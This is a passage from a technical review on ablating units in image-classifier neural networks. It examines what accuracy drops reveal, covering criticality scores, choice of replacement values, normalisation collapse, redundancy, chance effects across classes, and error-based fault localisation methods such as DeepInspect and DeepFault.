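Unit 19's overall drop looks large only because there are only ten classes. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so 11.6 points is roughly what the network would lose by misclassifying every 1. With 1,000 classes, misclassifying every image in one class would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a point.

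These numbers are far larger than those in AlexNet, mostly because a layer of 20 units has little redundancy. Even so, four of the 20 units hardly mattered, and some units could compensate for each other's loss. For one pair, removing both units made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s, though it classified those same images correctly when either unit was removed alone.

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether a damaged network can recover, using VGG-19, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They removed groups of filters instead of single units. They took out 25% of the filters in one of the two layers where damage hurt most, froze the layers before it and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) was within one point of its original value, even though the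 initial damage varied by up to 30 points depending on the group removed. Accuracy still recovered to within four points after they repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone.

So the filters whose removal hurt most were mostly replaceable, because the remaining filters held enough information to perform the same function. A filter's high impact in VGG-19 reflects how the trained network happens to distribute computation. However, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual weights instead of units and found that retraining could not repair the loss of a narrow band, around the largest 0.1%.

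### Scoring filters as single points of failure

Engineers who build safety-critical systems look for single points of failure, meaning components that can bring down the whole system on their own. Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, a paper for the SafeAI workshop, applied the idea to image classifiers for self-driving cars. They set one filter's weights to zero, run an image through the network and score the filter by what happens to the answer. If $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct class before masking, $p'$ is its confidence in that class afterwards, and $q$ is its confidence in whichever wrong class wins, then

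$$\text{criticality} = \begin{cases} p - p' & \text{if the answer stays correct} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1-q} & \text{if a wrong class wins with } q < 0.5 \\[4pt] 2 & \text{if a wrong class wins with } q \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The full method also has a threshold below which a loss of confidence counts as zero, but Diviš and Hrúz set the threshold to zero in their experiments so that every filter would get a score.

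If the intact network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a mountain bike, a filter whose removal lowers this to 60% scores 0.3. If removing the filter instead makes another class the top prediction, the filter scores about 1.67 when the network's confidence in that class is 40%, and 2 when it is 70%. Any score above 1 means that removing the filter changed the top prediction.

Scores can also be negative. If masking a filter raises confidence from 90% to 95%, the filter scores −0.05, and Diviš and Hrúz call it "anti-critical" for that class. In the last layer, the equivalent is a unit with a negative weight difference. The same filter can be critical for the rival class, so deleting it doesn't necessarily improve the classifier. In the digit network, removing one unit improved recognition of 5s but lowered overall accuracy by 25 points.

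Diviš and Hrúz scored every filter in four ImageNet networks using 150 photographs each of mountain bikes and street signs. VGG16 and ResNet50V2 kept high accuracy when any of their 20 most critical filters was masked, but MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which were designed to be small and efficient, did not. Their most critical filters were in early projection layers, which compress many channels into a few, so each channel presumably carries more information. In MobileNetV2, average accuracy under masking stayed below about 80% until around the 50th most critical filter.

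The intact network classified every photograph used with more than 80% confidence. With a softmax, this means the correct class's score was at least 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) higher than any other class's. A change in the predicted class of such an image after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the image was near a decision boundary.

Diviš and Hrúz then tested adversarial images, which they made by nudging each pixel in the direction that increased the network's error, for up to 20 steps. They masked the filters that had ranked as most critical on clean images and classified the attacked images again. If attacks worked only through critical filters, masking those filters should have restored the correct answers. It generally didn't, although masking a few filters in the projection layers of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 did raise accuracy. Diviš and Hrúz concluded that the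 results had not confirmed the hypothesis.

I wouldn't conclude much from this result either way. The correct class needs a critical filter by definition, so masking the filter removes evidence for the right answer along with whatever the attack did to it. The network could fail to recover even if the attack had worked entirely through that filter. Where masking did help, the attacked images had been made for the unmasked network, and an attack adapted to the masked network might well have succeeded again.

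### Which units could mark a boundary?

A boundary separates particular classes, so a unit can mark a boundary only if removing it affects some pairs of classes much more than others. Unit 12 in the digit network is too general, since removing it severely harms the classification of four digits and does some harm to two more. Many units in early layers are probably also too general, because every later detector builds on them. Morcos and colleagues found that ablation did more damage in early layers than in later ones in all three of their networks.

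Units that matter for one or two classes, such as the waterfall unit, are better candidates, but a list of class accuracy drops can still suggest the wrong boundary. Removing AlexNet's bed unit hurt both youth hostels and bedrooms badly, which could be misread as evidence that the unit separates hostels from bedrooms. In the last layer of a network with non-negative outputs, zeroing a unit moves the boundary between two classes in one direction only. If more hostels are now on the bedroom side, fewer bedrooms can be on the hostel side, so the two classes can't both lose most of their images to each other.

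AlexNet has further layers after the bed unit, so this rule may not hold exactly. The more likely explanation is that the unit separates rooms with beds from rooms without them, and that the network mostly classified the hostel and bedroom images it lost as something other than hostels or bedrooms. A confusion matrix from before and after the ablation would settle the question, but Zhou and colleagues reported only how much accuracy each class lost.

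### Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks

In a vision transformer, the nearest equivalent of a channel is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each patch of the image separately. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the combination of units, one per layer, that most influenced the answer on each image, and set those units to zero together. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3 points in three transformers with ordinary supervised training. Zeroing the most active unit in each layer instead changed accuracy in those networks by less than 0.2 points.

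A drop of a few points in accuracy is large when only one of the thousands of units in each layer is removed. But Wang and colleagues chose the units separately for each image, using its correct label. Removing the same units for every image, as in the older experiments, would probably reduce accuracy less overall.

The drop was 26.5 points in a fourth transformer, MAE-B-16, which has almost the same structure as one of the other three but was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. As with dropout in AlexNet, the concentration of importance seems to depend heavily on how the network was trained.

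Wang and colleagues also kept only a few influential units per layer for each class and zeroed random portions of the rest. Accuracy held up well and was best with five units kept in each layer. They conclude that most units are redundant and only a sparse subset matters. Because they chose which units to keep separately for each class, some of that accuracy may come from biasing the network towards the class being tested. They also found that classes with similar meanings tend to use similar units, which fits the bed example. Units shared by several similar classes are more likely to separate the whole group from other classes than to separate its members from one another.

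*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces circuits, which are sets of connected units that represent a visual concept. In transformer-based vision models, removing these circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points.

Newer evidence from convolutional networks mostly concerns how much can be removed without harm. *ChannelExplorer* reports removing the lowest-ranked 74% of a network's channels with no change in average precision on ImageNet images. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base scored 88.23% on CIFAR-100 when intact and 87.50% after 90% of its channels were pruned.

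These results fit two explanations equally well. Importance may be concentrated in the remaining channels, or many different selections of 10% may work, so that no channel matters much on its own. The ConvNeXt-Base paper favours the second explanation, broad redundancy. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes a channel's relevance to the correct label from how easily other channels can replace it. In a pilot on ConvNeXt-T, a smaller model in the same family, the best pruning method based on local measures beat the best one based on the label in all three training runs, although the two properties were less distinct there than in older networks. A small ablation drop can therefore mean that a channel is irrelevant or that it has a good substitute.

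Important units seem to be concentrated where a network is narrow. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied models that describe images in words, which are not classifiers but contain similar vision networks. In one of them, perception failed only after the researchers masked 8–26% of the vision network's 239,616 units (at least 19,000). In the small connector that passes visual information to the language model, masking 0.33–1.63% of the 9,216 units (roughly 30 to 150) was enough. The connector resembles the narrow projection layers of MobileNetV2 in this respect.

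*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier findings that a hidden layer in a large neural network often contains a few activations, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These activations are not redundant and act as fixed biases. Zeroing one should do a lot of damage, but a value that stays nearly constant from image to image can't distinguish a particular pair of classes.

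Small, well-chosen sets of units still matter far more than random sets in recent networks, including transformers. But this evidence comes from groups of units, so it can't confirm that removing one fixed unit from a modern classifier would halve its accuracy on a class, as removing the waterfall unit did in AlexNet.

### Looking beyond clean images

Apart from the adversarial test by Diviš and Hrúz, nearly all of these experiments compare a network with and without certain units on ordinary images. A large, repeatable drop in performance is good evidence that the trained network uses those units to classify clean images. But these experiments don't measure how far each image was from the decision boundary in the intact network, or how much a unit's output changes when the image changes slightly. A researcher would need both measurements for the same units to tell whether high-impact units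 are as hard to perturb as unit A in the three-unit example or as easy as unit B.

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) identifies channels in ResNet-18 that respond to a pattern in much the same way whatever its size. The researchers removed these channels from one block of the network and, for comparison, removed equal numbers of random channels, selected because removing them did more damage on images of normal size. When the researchers rescaled the images, removing the size-tolerant channels did disproportionately more damage than removing the random ones. A ranking based only on normal images would have put the random channels first. In a second block, few random channels did that much damage on normal images, so the researchers accepted controls whose removal left accuracy up to one percentage point higher than removing the size-tolerant channels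 did.

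## Other reasons accuracy can fall when a unit is removed

Accuracy can fall after an ablation for several reasons besides a fragile boundary, and a repeatable drop doesn't rule them out. For example, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. They damaged its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Damage to 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, damage to another 1,560 stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped only one.

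Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors carry out simple operations such as addition. The test required only that a game draw its first frame, so a lesion that stops only one game presumably hits an operation that only that game needs before that point. The chip is deterministic, so a second run would find the same 186 transistors, but that would not make them any more specific to a game.

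Jonas and Kording also measured the effect of a stuck transistor rather than a missing one, because they forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on. A classifier is far more redundant than this chip, in which 44% of the transistors are indispensable to every game, so we can't use the study to estimate how often ablation misleads in classifiers. But similar problems come up in image classifiers, starting with the choice of what to replace a unit with.

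### What replaces the unit

Ablation fixes a unit's output at some value, and the choice of value can itself lower accuracy. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage, deletion, which is the loss of the unit's information about the image, and spoofing, which is the effect of false information in the replacement value. If an experimenter fixes a waterfall unit at a high value, the later layers receive a sign of a waterfall even when the photograph shows an office. The classifier's answer may shift towards "waterfall", or the mixture of waterfall and office signals may be unlike anything in training, which makes the answer unreliable. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the classifier loses without the unit.

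Zero and mean ablation both use a constant. Resample ablation uses the unit's output on another image, picked at random. That value always occurs naturally, but it often doesn't fit what the other units are signalling. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_a(x),\, f(x))\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the intact network's output on image $x$, $f_a(x)$ is its output with the unit fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how much the two differ. In all four methods the replacement is independent of the image, so all four delete the same information. None can do less damage than optimal ablation. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from various constants, so it cannot be less than the damage from the least harmful of them. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond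 that of optimal ablation entirely to spoofing.

No formula gives the best constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the working parts of language models, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It stops early if the loss on separate validation data hasn't improved for 150 steps.

Li and Janson compared the methods by ablating whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference. It replaces a component's output with its output on a copy of the sentence with different names, which changes little besides the information the task needs.

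| Method | Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average output over a set of inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Output on another input, picked at random | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

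For the median component, then, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Zeroing also produced the ranking of components that agreed least with the reference. The exact percentages shouldn't be carried over to image classifiers, because they measure loss rather than accuracy and the components are much larger than a channel.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence, including from a vision network. It studies massive activations, the few very large values that act as fixed biases. Setting four of these to zero in one layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting the same four to their averages left it at 68.94%. The pattern was the same in the vision transformer of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching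 them with text. Zeroing its two largest activations lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, while replacing them with their averages made a negligible difference. A ranking based on zero ablation would therefore put these activations near the top, although they carry almost no information about the image.

Replacing a unit's output with its mean (mean ablation) can reduce accuracy more than replacing it with zero, as it did in the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. This may be because a unit right after a ReLU can output 0 on most images. If a unit outputs 0 on 95% of images and 10 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes, while 0 is its usual output.

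For a unit that only a few classes activate, the optimal constant is probably also close to zero, and removing the unit hurts those classes. Optimal ablation should therefore still show real effects on particular classes, such as that of the waterfall unit. If accuracy drops even with the optimal constant, the likely cause is missing information, but if it drops only when the unit is set to zero, the likely cause is the zero value itself.

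### Errors that pile up in one class

Removing a unit can shift every image's scores in the same direction. Suppose a unit in the last layer outputs about 4 on every image, with a weight of 0.5 for "bedroom" and −0.5 for "ski resort". Zeroing the unit lowers every bedroom score by about 2 and raises every ski resort score by about 2, so the classifier now labels some bedrooms as ski resorts. The unit never helped distinguish the two, because it responded equally to both. Zeroing it has the same effect as changing the constant terms in the two scores.

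Normalisation can produce a similar shift deeper in the network. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which turns a channel's value $x$ into

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation that the network stored during training. These stored statistics describe the intact network, so they go out of date when someone removes a unit. If the unit used to add 3 to $x$ on average, with $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, then $z$ falls by 2 on average. A ReLU may then silence the channel on most images.

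Saikumar and Varghese (2025) report an extreme case in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*. They removed the 90% of weights closest to zero from ResNet-20, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The pruned network assigned over 99.4% of images to a single class, and its accuracy fell from 91.57% to 11.79%, barely better than guessing. After pruning, each channel varied less from image to image, but the network still divided by the old, larger $\sigma$, so the differences between images shrank layer by layer. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, for example, only about 7% is left at the end.

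Saikumar and Varghese then passed 6,400 training images through the pruned network and stored the new means and variances, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose to 49.16%, which recovered a little under half of the loss, so their claim that the collapse is the root cause of the damage seems too strong for this network.

Removing one channel disrupts a network much less than removing 90% of its weights. ResNet-20 still had 89.98% accuracy after losing 40% of its weights, before recalibration. Removing a single channel should rarely make the network assign most images to one class, except perhaps in a very narrow layer.

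Vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes new statistics for each image, so there are no stored values to go out of date. But removing a unit still rescales the others. Suppose a layer has outputs of 12, 4 and 3 and divides them by their length, which is 13. Without the largest output, the length is 5, so the other two are 2.6 times as large after the division as they were before the removal.

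A default class is easy to spot in a confusion matrix, because errors from many unrelated classes land in the same column. If the cause were instead a close boundary between hostels and bedrooms, the errors would fall in one or two cells. Mean ablation avoids the constant part of the shift. In a network with batch normalisation, researchers can also recalibrate the normalisation statistics after the ablation and count the errors again.

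### Early channels

Each filter in an ordinary convolutional layer takes every channel of the previous layer as input. Removing a first-layer channel therefore changes the input to every filter in the second layer and, through them, nearly everything that follows. The drop in accuracy may reflect the channel's position in the network more than what it detects. That would help explain why Morcos and colleagues found more damage in early layers, and why Diviš and Hrúz found the critical filters of two small networks in those layers.

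*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces a collapse of this kind in networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, not in image classifiers. Pruning every layer by the same proportion left the first layer of a convolutional detector with only 38 weights. After fine-tuning, a few of the surviving first-layer channels had wrong stored means, which caused the collapse and damaged 17 classes of traffic. Recalibrating the statistics with one pass of unlabelled training data cut the number of damaged classes to one, and the detector then identified 67.5% of attacks exactly, close to the unpruned version's 70.5%. Someone looking only at the accuracy drops would have seen 17 weak classes, although most of the damage came from a few wrong means in the first layer.

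A unit's position in the network also complicates comparisons between ablation and attacks, because an attack on the image enters through the early channels. If disrupting early channels tends to do more damage in both tests, pooling units from all layers will produce a correlation between importance and vulnerability, even if no single layer has one. Differences between layers in kernel size or weight size could have the same effect. A fair comparison therefore uses units from one layer, as the definition of a high-impact unit requires.

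Removing a unit can also lower accuracy because the unit supplies general-purpose information, in which case the drop doesn't point to any particular boundary. This is the case if no single downstream connection accounts for much of the drop and most classes lose a little accuracy. Li and Janson describe a way to cut one connection at a time, in which one downstream component receives the replacement value while all the others still receive the unit's real output. Comparing the unit's removal with a random disturbance of equal size, as in the MambaVision study, would show whether the layer is sensitive to any change.

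### Information that other units also carry

A trained classifier can depend on a unit even when the same information is available elsewhere. Suppose units P and Q always have identical outputs, but training happened to put all the weight on P. Removing P ruins the classifier's accuracy, but moving P's weight to Q restores it completely.

To check for this, a researcher measures the drop in accuracy twice after the ablation, once with the later weights fixed and once after refitting them to the altered outputs. A drop with fixed weights shows that the classifier relies on the unit, and if it remains after refitting, that suggests the information is gone.

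*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests in a supplementary case study of V-JEPA2, a model that learns from video. One dataset, TouchMoment, consists of clips that end either when a hand touches an object or half a second earlier. V-JEPA2 stayed fixed, and a linear classifier used the 1,024 channels of one of its layers to predict whether a clip ended in a touch.

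1. On one group of videos, Jin and colleagues ranked the channels by how well each one alone separated the two kinds of clip.
2. On a second group, they trained the classifier.
3. They replaced the 50 top-ranked channels with their averages and tested the classifier on a third group, first as it was and then after refitting it on the second group.
4. They did the same with 50 random channels and subtracted that loss.

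They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen touch clip above a randomly chosen clip without a touch. Guessing gives 0.5. At layer 18, removing the top-ranked channels lowered the fixed classifier's AUROC by 0.052 more than removing the random ones did. For the refitted classifier, the difference was only 0.001. For DINOv2, a model trained on still images, the differences at one layer were 0.074 with the fixed classifier and 0.007 with the refitted one.

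Almost all of the extra damage therefore came from weights that depended on these particular channels, rather than from lost information. The ranking was also quite stable, as the top 50 channels from different splits of the videos overlapped strongly, so stability doesn't prove that a set of channels is irreplaceable. These figures are for sets of 50 channels in a two-class task, and the refit involved one linear classifier, not the later layers of a deep network. VGG-19's recovery after retraining suggests that damage from removing groups of filters in a full image classifier can also come from dependent weights rather than lost information.

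Refitting is less informative about attacks, because an attacker faces the weights as they are. In the example with P and Q, the classifier depends entirely on P. If P is easy to perturb, it doesn't help that Q has the same information.

Jin and colleagues also tried something closer to an attack. They replaced the values of the 50 top-ranked channels with those from a clip of the opposite kind and tested the fixed classifier. At layer 18 its AUROC was 0.686, compared with 0.890 when they swapped random channels and 0.898 when the values came from a clip of the same kind. These channels can strongly affect the existing classifier, even though it could learn to do without them. It is still unknown whether a small change to the video could produce such values. Jin and colleagues inserted them directly into stored, averaged features, which an attacker who controls only the input can't do.

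### Redundancy and units that work together

Ablating one unit can hide its importance if another unit does the same job, and can exaggerate it if several units are all necessary. Suppose a network is 90% accurate with two units in place and 50% accurate without the signal they produce. If either unit can produce the signal alone, removing one leaves accuracy at 90%, so neither unit appears to matter. If the signal requires both units, removing either one lowers accuracy to 50%, so each appears responsible for the full 40-point drop.

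| Arrangement | Loss from removing either unit | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Both units are necessary | 40 points | 40 points | 20 points |

If both units are necessary, removing either one alone lowers accuracy by 40 points, so single-unit ablation identifies both as high-impact. Their losses add up to 80 points, although accuracy can fall by only 40 in total.

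The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou used, averages the loss from removing a given unit over every order in which the units could be removed. It gives redundant units credit, but it is 20 points in both rows, so it can't distinguish a spare unit from an essential one. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses does distinguish them. The joint loss is 40 points larger than the sum if either unit is enough, and 40 points smaller if both are necessary. Researchers who use the Shapley value also still have to choose what replaces a removed unit, since, as Li and Janson note, it can be combined with any ablation method.

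In V-JEPA2, channel 407 looked important but made little difference when removed alone. It ranked among the top 50 channels at layer 22 in all 20 splits of the TouchMoment videos. When Jin and colleagues masked only that channel, the fixed classifier lost 0.00059 AUROC, slightly less than the 0.00061 it lost from masking a random channel. The other frequently top-ranked channels also had little effect on their own.

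Training affects how redundant a network's units are. Li and Janson point out that dropout trains the later layers to treat zero as a missing value, so zero ablation measures deletion more accurately. Dropout also trains the network to spread a computation over many units, which would explain why class accuracy fell less in the AlexNet trained with dropout.

The remedy is to remove units in pairs or larger groups, which takes a lot of computation. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and vastly more groups of three or more. A realistic test covers groups that researchers already have reason to suspect, such as units that respond to similar images, along with random groups of the same size.

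### The worst of a thousand classes

A short calculation shows how large the worst class accuracy drop can get by chance alone. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 50 test images in each of 1,000 classes, and removing a unit gives every image the same 1% chance of flipping, regardless of class. The probability that a class loses exactly $k$ images is

$$\binom{50}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{50-k}$$

and multiplying this by 1,000 gives the number of classes to expect.

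| Images lost | Drop in class accuracy | Expected number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 605 |
| 1 | 2 points | 306 |
| 2 | 4 points | 76 |
| 3 | 6 points | 12 |
| 4 | 8 points | 1.5 |
| 5 or more | 10 points or more | 0.15 |

About 14 classes lose three or more images. The probability that at least one class loses four or more is about 80%, so the worst class typically loses four, or 8 points, while overall accuracy falls by one point. There is no class-specific effect by construction, but if the worst class were "ambulance", a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit is specific to ambulances.

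Searching through many units makes this worse. With 512 units and independent flips, the largest drop for any combination of unit and class would typically be six images, or 12 percentage points.

The waterfall unit's 50-point drop is far too large to arise in this way, but we can be much less sure of that for drops of around 10 points on ImageNet.

The simplest check is to find the class whose accuracy drops most on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half. In the example, that class would lose about one point on the second half, like any other class. A real class effect would reappear at nearly full size.

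Actual flips are also less evenly spread than in the example, because the images closest to a tie flip most easily, whichever unit is removed. If the same class loses the most accuracy when many different units are removed, it probably has many images with narrow margins. That would be some evidence of a close boundary, at least in terms of scores, but the narrow margins would be a property of the class, and no particular unit would mark them. Removing random units that shift the scores by a similar amount would reveal this.

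The search in the other direction, from a class to the units behind it, is noisy too. According to Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, swapping a few of the images that represent a class can change which units a method selects. For "African crocodile", one of the unstable units responded to birds, while a unit for teeth was stable. Their remedy is to run the selection many times, deleting each image with probability $p$ in each run, and to keep a unit only if it turns up in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. The decision to keep a unit then provably survives any $r$ changes to the set of images, with high statistical confidence, as long as

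$$p^r \geq 1.5 - \tau$$

The term $p^r$ is the probability that the random deletion removes all $r$ of the changed images, in which case the changes can't affect the selection. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers five changed images. On images unlike those used for the selection, the stable units achieved accuracy up to 56% higher than the usual selection, with up to 41% fewer units. The guarantee applies only to which units the method selects, so it would cover a unit that responds to a misleading background if that background appears in most of the images.

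### Which control rules out which explanation

If removing a unit still lowers accuracy on a class after all the controls for the rival explanations, the unit carries information that the classifier uses for that class and can't easily get elsewhere. None of these controls measures a boundary. The direct test for a fragile boundary is in the first row of the table.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
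|---|---|---|
| Fragile boundary | Small image changes flip many images of the affected classes while every unit is in place | Measure distances to the boundary in the intact network |
| Harmful replacement value | The drop changes a lot with the value used | Repeat with zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation |
| Shift to a default class | Errors from many unrelated classes land in one column of the confusion matrix | Use mean ablation, or recalibrate batch normalisation, and count the errors again |
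| Early position | Many classes lose accuracy, and other disturbances in the same layer do similar damage | Compare units within one layer, add a random disturbance of equal size, and cut single connections |
| Information available elsewhere | The loss is large with fixed later weights and nearly disappears after refitting | Run the fixed and the refitted test, each against random units |
| Redundancy or interaction | The joint loss differs from the sum of the single losses | Remove units in pairs and groups |
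| Selection of the worst class | The drop shrinks towards the average on new images | Choose the class on one half of the images and measure it on the other |

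## Channels and boundaries found by grouping errors by class confusion

Researchers can also start from a classifier's errors rather than from removing units. They group the errors by true and predicted class, then look for units that behave differently on those images. These methods are fairly good at finding pairs of classes that a network confuses, and there is some evidence that such classes are also easier to attack. The evidence about individual channels is much weaker, because most studies only observe which units are active during errors, and attempts to remove or retrain the suspected units have brought little or no improvement.

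### Class pairs with similar activity

A network may confuse two classes because it represents them in nearly the same way. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, built a tool called DeepInspect on this idea. For each unit $N_j$ and class $C_i$, it computes how often the unit's output exceeds a threshold of 0.5:

$$P(N_j \mid C_i) = \frac{\text{number of images of class } C_i \text{ on which } N_j \text{ exceeds } 0.5}{\text{number of images of class } C_i}$$

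These rates form a profile of the class, with one entry per unit. The distance between classes $a$ and $b$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their profiles:

$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(P(N_j \mid a) - P(N_j \mid b)\big)^2}$$

For example, a network with three units might have rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for cats, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for dogs, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for ships. The distance between cats and dogs is then 0.14, and the distance between cats and ships is 1.28. DeepInspect flags every pair of classes whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average for all pairs.

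The tool sorts images by the class the network predicts, so it needs no labels. This suits a customer who has bought a trained network and wants to check it on unlabelled photographs. It also makes the method slightly circular, because a cat that the network misclassifies as a dog counts towards the dog profile. This probably makes the profiles of confused classes more similar.

Tian and colleagues checked the flags against labelled test images. They counted a pair of classes as truly confused if its error rate, averaged over both directions, was more than one standard deviation above the mean. The table gives their results for four of the eight networks they tested. A COCO photograph can show several kinds of object.

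| Images and network | Pairs flagged | Truly confused pairs among them | Share of all confused pairs found | Truly confused among the closest 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 394 | 138 (35%) | 78% | 31 of 31 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 790 | 206 (26%) | 72% | 39 of 49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet trained to resist attacks | 8 | 5 (63%) | 100% | not reported |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73,971 | 4,014 (5%) | 62% | 1,073 of 4,995 |

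Picking pairs at random would have given 6% truly confused pairs on CIFAR-100 and 1.3% on ImageNet, so similar profiles clearly carry information about confusion. Precision on ImageNet is low partly because the cut-off flagged about 15% of all pairs, when only about 1.3% were truly confused. Even a perfect ranking could not have exceeded 9% precision at that cut-off. The average precision of 72.6% in Tian and colleagues' summary matches the mean of the closest-1% lists across five datasets and is well above what the default cut-off achieves.

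Comparing the profiles of thousands of units may also be unnecessary. As a baseline, Tian and colleagues compared only the last layer's weights for each class. On ImageNet, of the 1% of class pairs closest by this measure, 32% were truly confused, compared with 21% for DeepInspect. This fits the margin formula, since a network has little basis for separating two classes whose weights are nearly the same. On CIFAR-100, however, DeepInspect was clearly better, at 80% compared with 45%.

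DeepInspect identifies pairs of classes that a classifier may confuse, but not the units that cause the confusion. A researcher could look for units that fire equally often for both classes, but such a unit doesn't necessarily cause the confusion. In the invented network, for example, the third unit adds nothing to the distance between cats and dogs because it detects something found on ships.

### Units that are active during errors

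Software engineers often look for bugs by comparing which lines of code run in failed tests with which run in successful ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied the same method to units. For each unit, they count the wrongly classified images on which it is active ($a_f$) or inactive ($n_f$), and the correctly classified images on which it is active ($a_s$) or inactive ($n_s$). They do this separately for each class, then turn the counts into a suspiciousness score with one of three formulas:

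$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f}}{\dfrac{a_f}{a_f+n_f} + \dfrac{a_s}{a_s+n_s}}$$

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f+n_f)(a_f+a_s)}}$$

$$D^{*} = \frac{a_f^{\,3}}{a_s+n_f}$$

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 cat photographs correctly and takes the other 20 for dogs. A unit that detects floppy ears is active on 16 of the errors and 9 of the correctly classified cats. Its Ochiai score is

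$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{20 \times 25}} \approx 0.72$$

The table compares it with two other invented units.

| Unit | Active on errors (of 20) | Active on correct answers (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 16 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 315 |
| Fur | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |
| Rare pattern | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.6 |

The fur unit is active on every error and every correct answer, so no formula ranks it first. Tarantula ranks the rare-pattern unit highest, because it gives a perfect score to any unit that is active on at least one error and never on a correct answer. Ochiai and D\* also count the 17 errors on which that unit was inactive, and rank it last.

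### What happens when suspicious units fire

To test the most suspicious units, Eniser and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and changed the pixels in the direction that, on average, raised those units' outputs. No pixel could change by more than 10% of its range. They argued that if these units were at fault, the network should misclassify the changed images more often than images changed to raise the outputs of random units.

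The test covered three fully connected networks for handwritten digits and three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were 70% to 76% accurate, far below modern classifiers. The table gives the share of modified images that four of the six networks misclassified when the test targeted ten units.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 30 units | 77% | 80% | 77% | 25% |
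| Digits, 6 layers of 25 units | 60% | 77% | 74% | 14% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 20 units | 87% | 87% | 87% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, smallest network | 80% | 84% | 10% | 21% |

On digits, exciting the units picked by any of the three formulas caused far more errors than exciting random units. On CIFAR-10, D\* was no better than chance in any of the three networks. In the largest of these, only Tarantula had a large advantage over random selection. Exciting the units Ochiai picked caused errors on 12% of images, compared with 9% for random units.

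Part of the difference between the formulas may come from which layers the suspects are in. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, D\*, unlike Tarantula, mostly picked units in early layers. Eniser and colleagues noticed that images were more likely to fool the network when the suspects were in deeper layers. They chose random units that were spread over the layers similarly to the suspects, but a single random set can't match three formulas that mostly pick units from different layers.

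### Why activity during errors is only a correlation

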